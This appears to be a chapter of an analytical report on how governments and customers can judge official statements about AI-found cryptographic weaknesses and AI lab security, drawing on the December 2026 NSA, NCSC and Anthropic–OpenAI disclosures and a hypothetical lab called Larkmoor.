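On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind new "post-quantum" encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Rumours were also spreading that an AI lab had cracked RSA-2048, an older standard used throughout online finance. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was examining that claim and would not comment further until it had finished, according to The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026).

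On 2 December the NSA (2026) told operators of America's most sensitive systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It said AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting cryptography "currently in use", and that these, alongside quantum computers, posed a "significant threat". In a separate statement that day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". 凤凰网's *NSA警告AI企业密码学新发现构成重大威胁 敦促加快后量子密码迁移* (2026), relaying Reuters, noted that neither statement named the algorithms, the companies or the effects.

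*Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) describes the NSA as disagreeing with the rest of the government. But the NSA had signed both statements, and a threat can be significant without being immediate. A single text with one sentence on the threat's significance and another on its immediacy would have prevented much of the confusion.

Britain confirmed the discovery the next day. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, which had directed the work on Huawei, told journalists that it was "new" and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The prime minister's office also agreed with the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

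The NSA had left unclear whether the discovery was related to Anthropic's lattice papers, and Whitehouse clarified that it was not. He also said he didn't expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, which it would have found hard to defend if it had privately expected a disaster.

But the NCSC had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about who had made it to the NSA. His reported remarks leave open whether British mathematicians had reproduced the attack or had only read about it. This makes a large difference to how much his word adds. Suppose that a reader gives the American claim an 80% chance of being true, and that Britain would confirm 95% of true claims. If it checks for itself and would confirm only 10% of false ones, the chance rises to:

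(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 97%

If it mostly takes its ally's word, and would confirm 80% of false claims, the chance rises only to:

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 83%

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the new post-quantum standards were unaffected. They had consulted the government closely about what to disclose, so their statement was not fully independent of the NSA's. They also brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. That is stronger evidence than their statement because it costs money and outsiders can check part of it by connecting to the companies' websites and seeing which encryption they offer.

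Outsiders still could not check which algorithms were weak, how much work an attack would take, or whether it needed a quantum computer. They also could not tell whether the NSA had already known of the weaknesses and used them, a question Soghoian (2026) raises in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. He describes the NSA as the most useful source of technical information that week, even though many cryptographers regard it as a malicious actor. NIST's short statement named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private findings.

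Soghoian describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from which algorithms the NSA's guidance had flagged that there was an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves. If he was right, secrecy hid less from capable attackers than officials hoped, and ordinary users were left with only a rumour.

Anthropic had been able to say much more in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named the targets of two attacks, the proposed signature scheme HAWK and a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack endangered a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme to see whether it recovered keys. The AES result was harder to check, because even a computer-verified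 proof needs experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

Foreign governments could also examine the lattice papers. A group of outside cryptographers saw the papers about two weeks early and published a review. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, broadly agreed with the group and explained that the main attack would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which makes it useless in practice. The French had no published paper to assess for the secret findings.

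The American advice was still easy to act on. Organisations already planned to replace their encryption, so they could start sooner without believing everything the NSA said. *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026) reported that the BSI recommended a quick switch to quantum-safe encryption. German authorities did not rule out shortening their deadlines, according to Claessens (2026) in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*. ANSSI recommended combining old and new methods, so that an attacker has to break both. A buyer who suspects that the new standards hide another Dual_EC can therefore adopt them without relying on them alone.

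No such hedge exists for a customer of Larkmoor, who either gives the company her data or doesn't.

### When the government is fighting the developer

A government may also be in a dispute with the company it assesses. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

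Two courts then reached different conclusions about designations under different laws, as HSF Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

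Neither ruling was about how easily a thief could copy Anthropic's weights. But a foreign customer who sees the words "supply-chain risk" could easily think the Pentagon had found the company's security poor. The California ruling also gives her reason to doubt the next official label, since a judge has found that officials used one to punish a company. American courts' power to examine such decisions might reassure her somewhat, but the split between the rulings shows that she can't count on courts to overturn a bad one.

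Readers would have a strong reason to believe an NSA report that Anthropic protected its weights well, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon and the finding would be awkward for the department, given its dispute with Anthropic. If the NSA reported that the protection was poor, they would wonder whether it was continuing that dispute. They should also be more sceptical of praise for a rival that had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Yet in December the White House promoted a joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on cryptography, so a dispute with one part of the government doesn't rule out cooperation with another.

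The agency can limit the damage by giving every lab the same test and disclosing any dispute or large contract between its parent department and the company. For a lab in open conflict with the Pentagon, someone outside the Pentagon should lead the assessment, preferably with an ally's staff on the team.

### Three foreign readers of the Larkmoor statement

| Reader | Evidence it can get | Main doubt | What would help most |
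| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allied government | The public text and perhaps the classified annex | Whether officials softened the finding to protect sales | Its own testers at the next exercise |
| Customer in a neutral country | The public text | Whether the American government can reach its data | A clear limit on what the statement covers, and tests of its own |
| Rival government | The public text and whatever its spies learn | Almost any good news | Results that it can reproduce |

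The ally could read the annex's estimate of the foreign intelligence service's chances. It might then keep its most sensitive work off Larkmoor's models, but couldn't tell its own hospitals why. Suppose that it sends two testers to a retest in late April 2027, after Larkmoor has replaced the cooling contractor's connection. Its agency could publish this:

> Two of our staff took part in the April retest of Larkmoor. They chose three of the 12 attacks, used their own tools and saw the raw results of all 12. They agree with the American agency's public conclusion about criminal groups, based on what they saw and not on anything the agency told us. We did not examine whether any government can obtain customers' data from Larkmoor. Our government buys Larkmoor's models.

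Britain's confirmation in December lacked the fourth sentence. The fifth is mainly for the customer in the neutral country, who might otherwise read a statement about thieves as a promise about governments. She has no annex to read, but she can compare the two agencies' accounts. She can also keep her most sensitive records away from Larkmoor, since she couldn't learn much from any certificate about what American officials can lawfully demand.

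A rival government would probably believe the admission that Larkmoor failed in October, because the agency had nothing obvious to gain by inventing it. It would discount the claim that Larkmoor improved in November and study the text for hints about what the Americans know. The foreign intelligence service that has been watching the cooling contractor may already understand the unfixed weakness better than any customer does.

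Rivals do accept evidence they can test. China is choosing its own encryption standards, and in September 2026 it published 119 proposals for researchers anywhere to attack, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). Researchers at universities in Finland and China compiled 556 security findings in the first two months. They could test the proposals without having to trust the Chinese government. Larkmoor can't publish its defences for everyone to attack, so a rival will have to rely mostly on its own spies.
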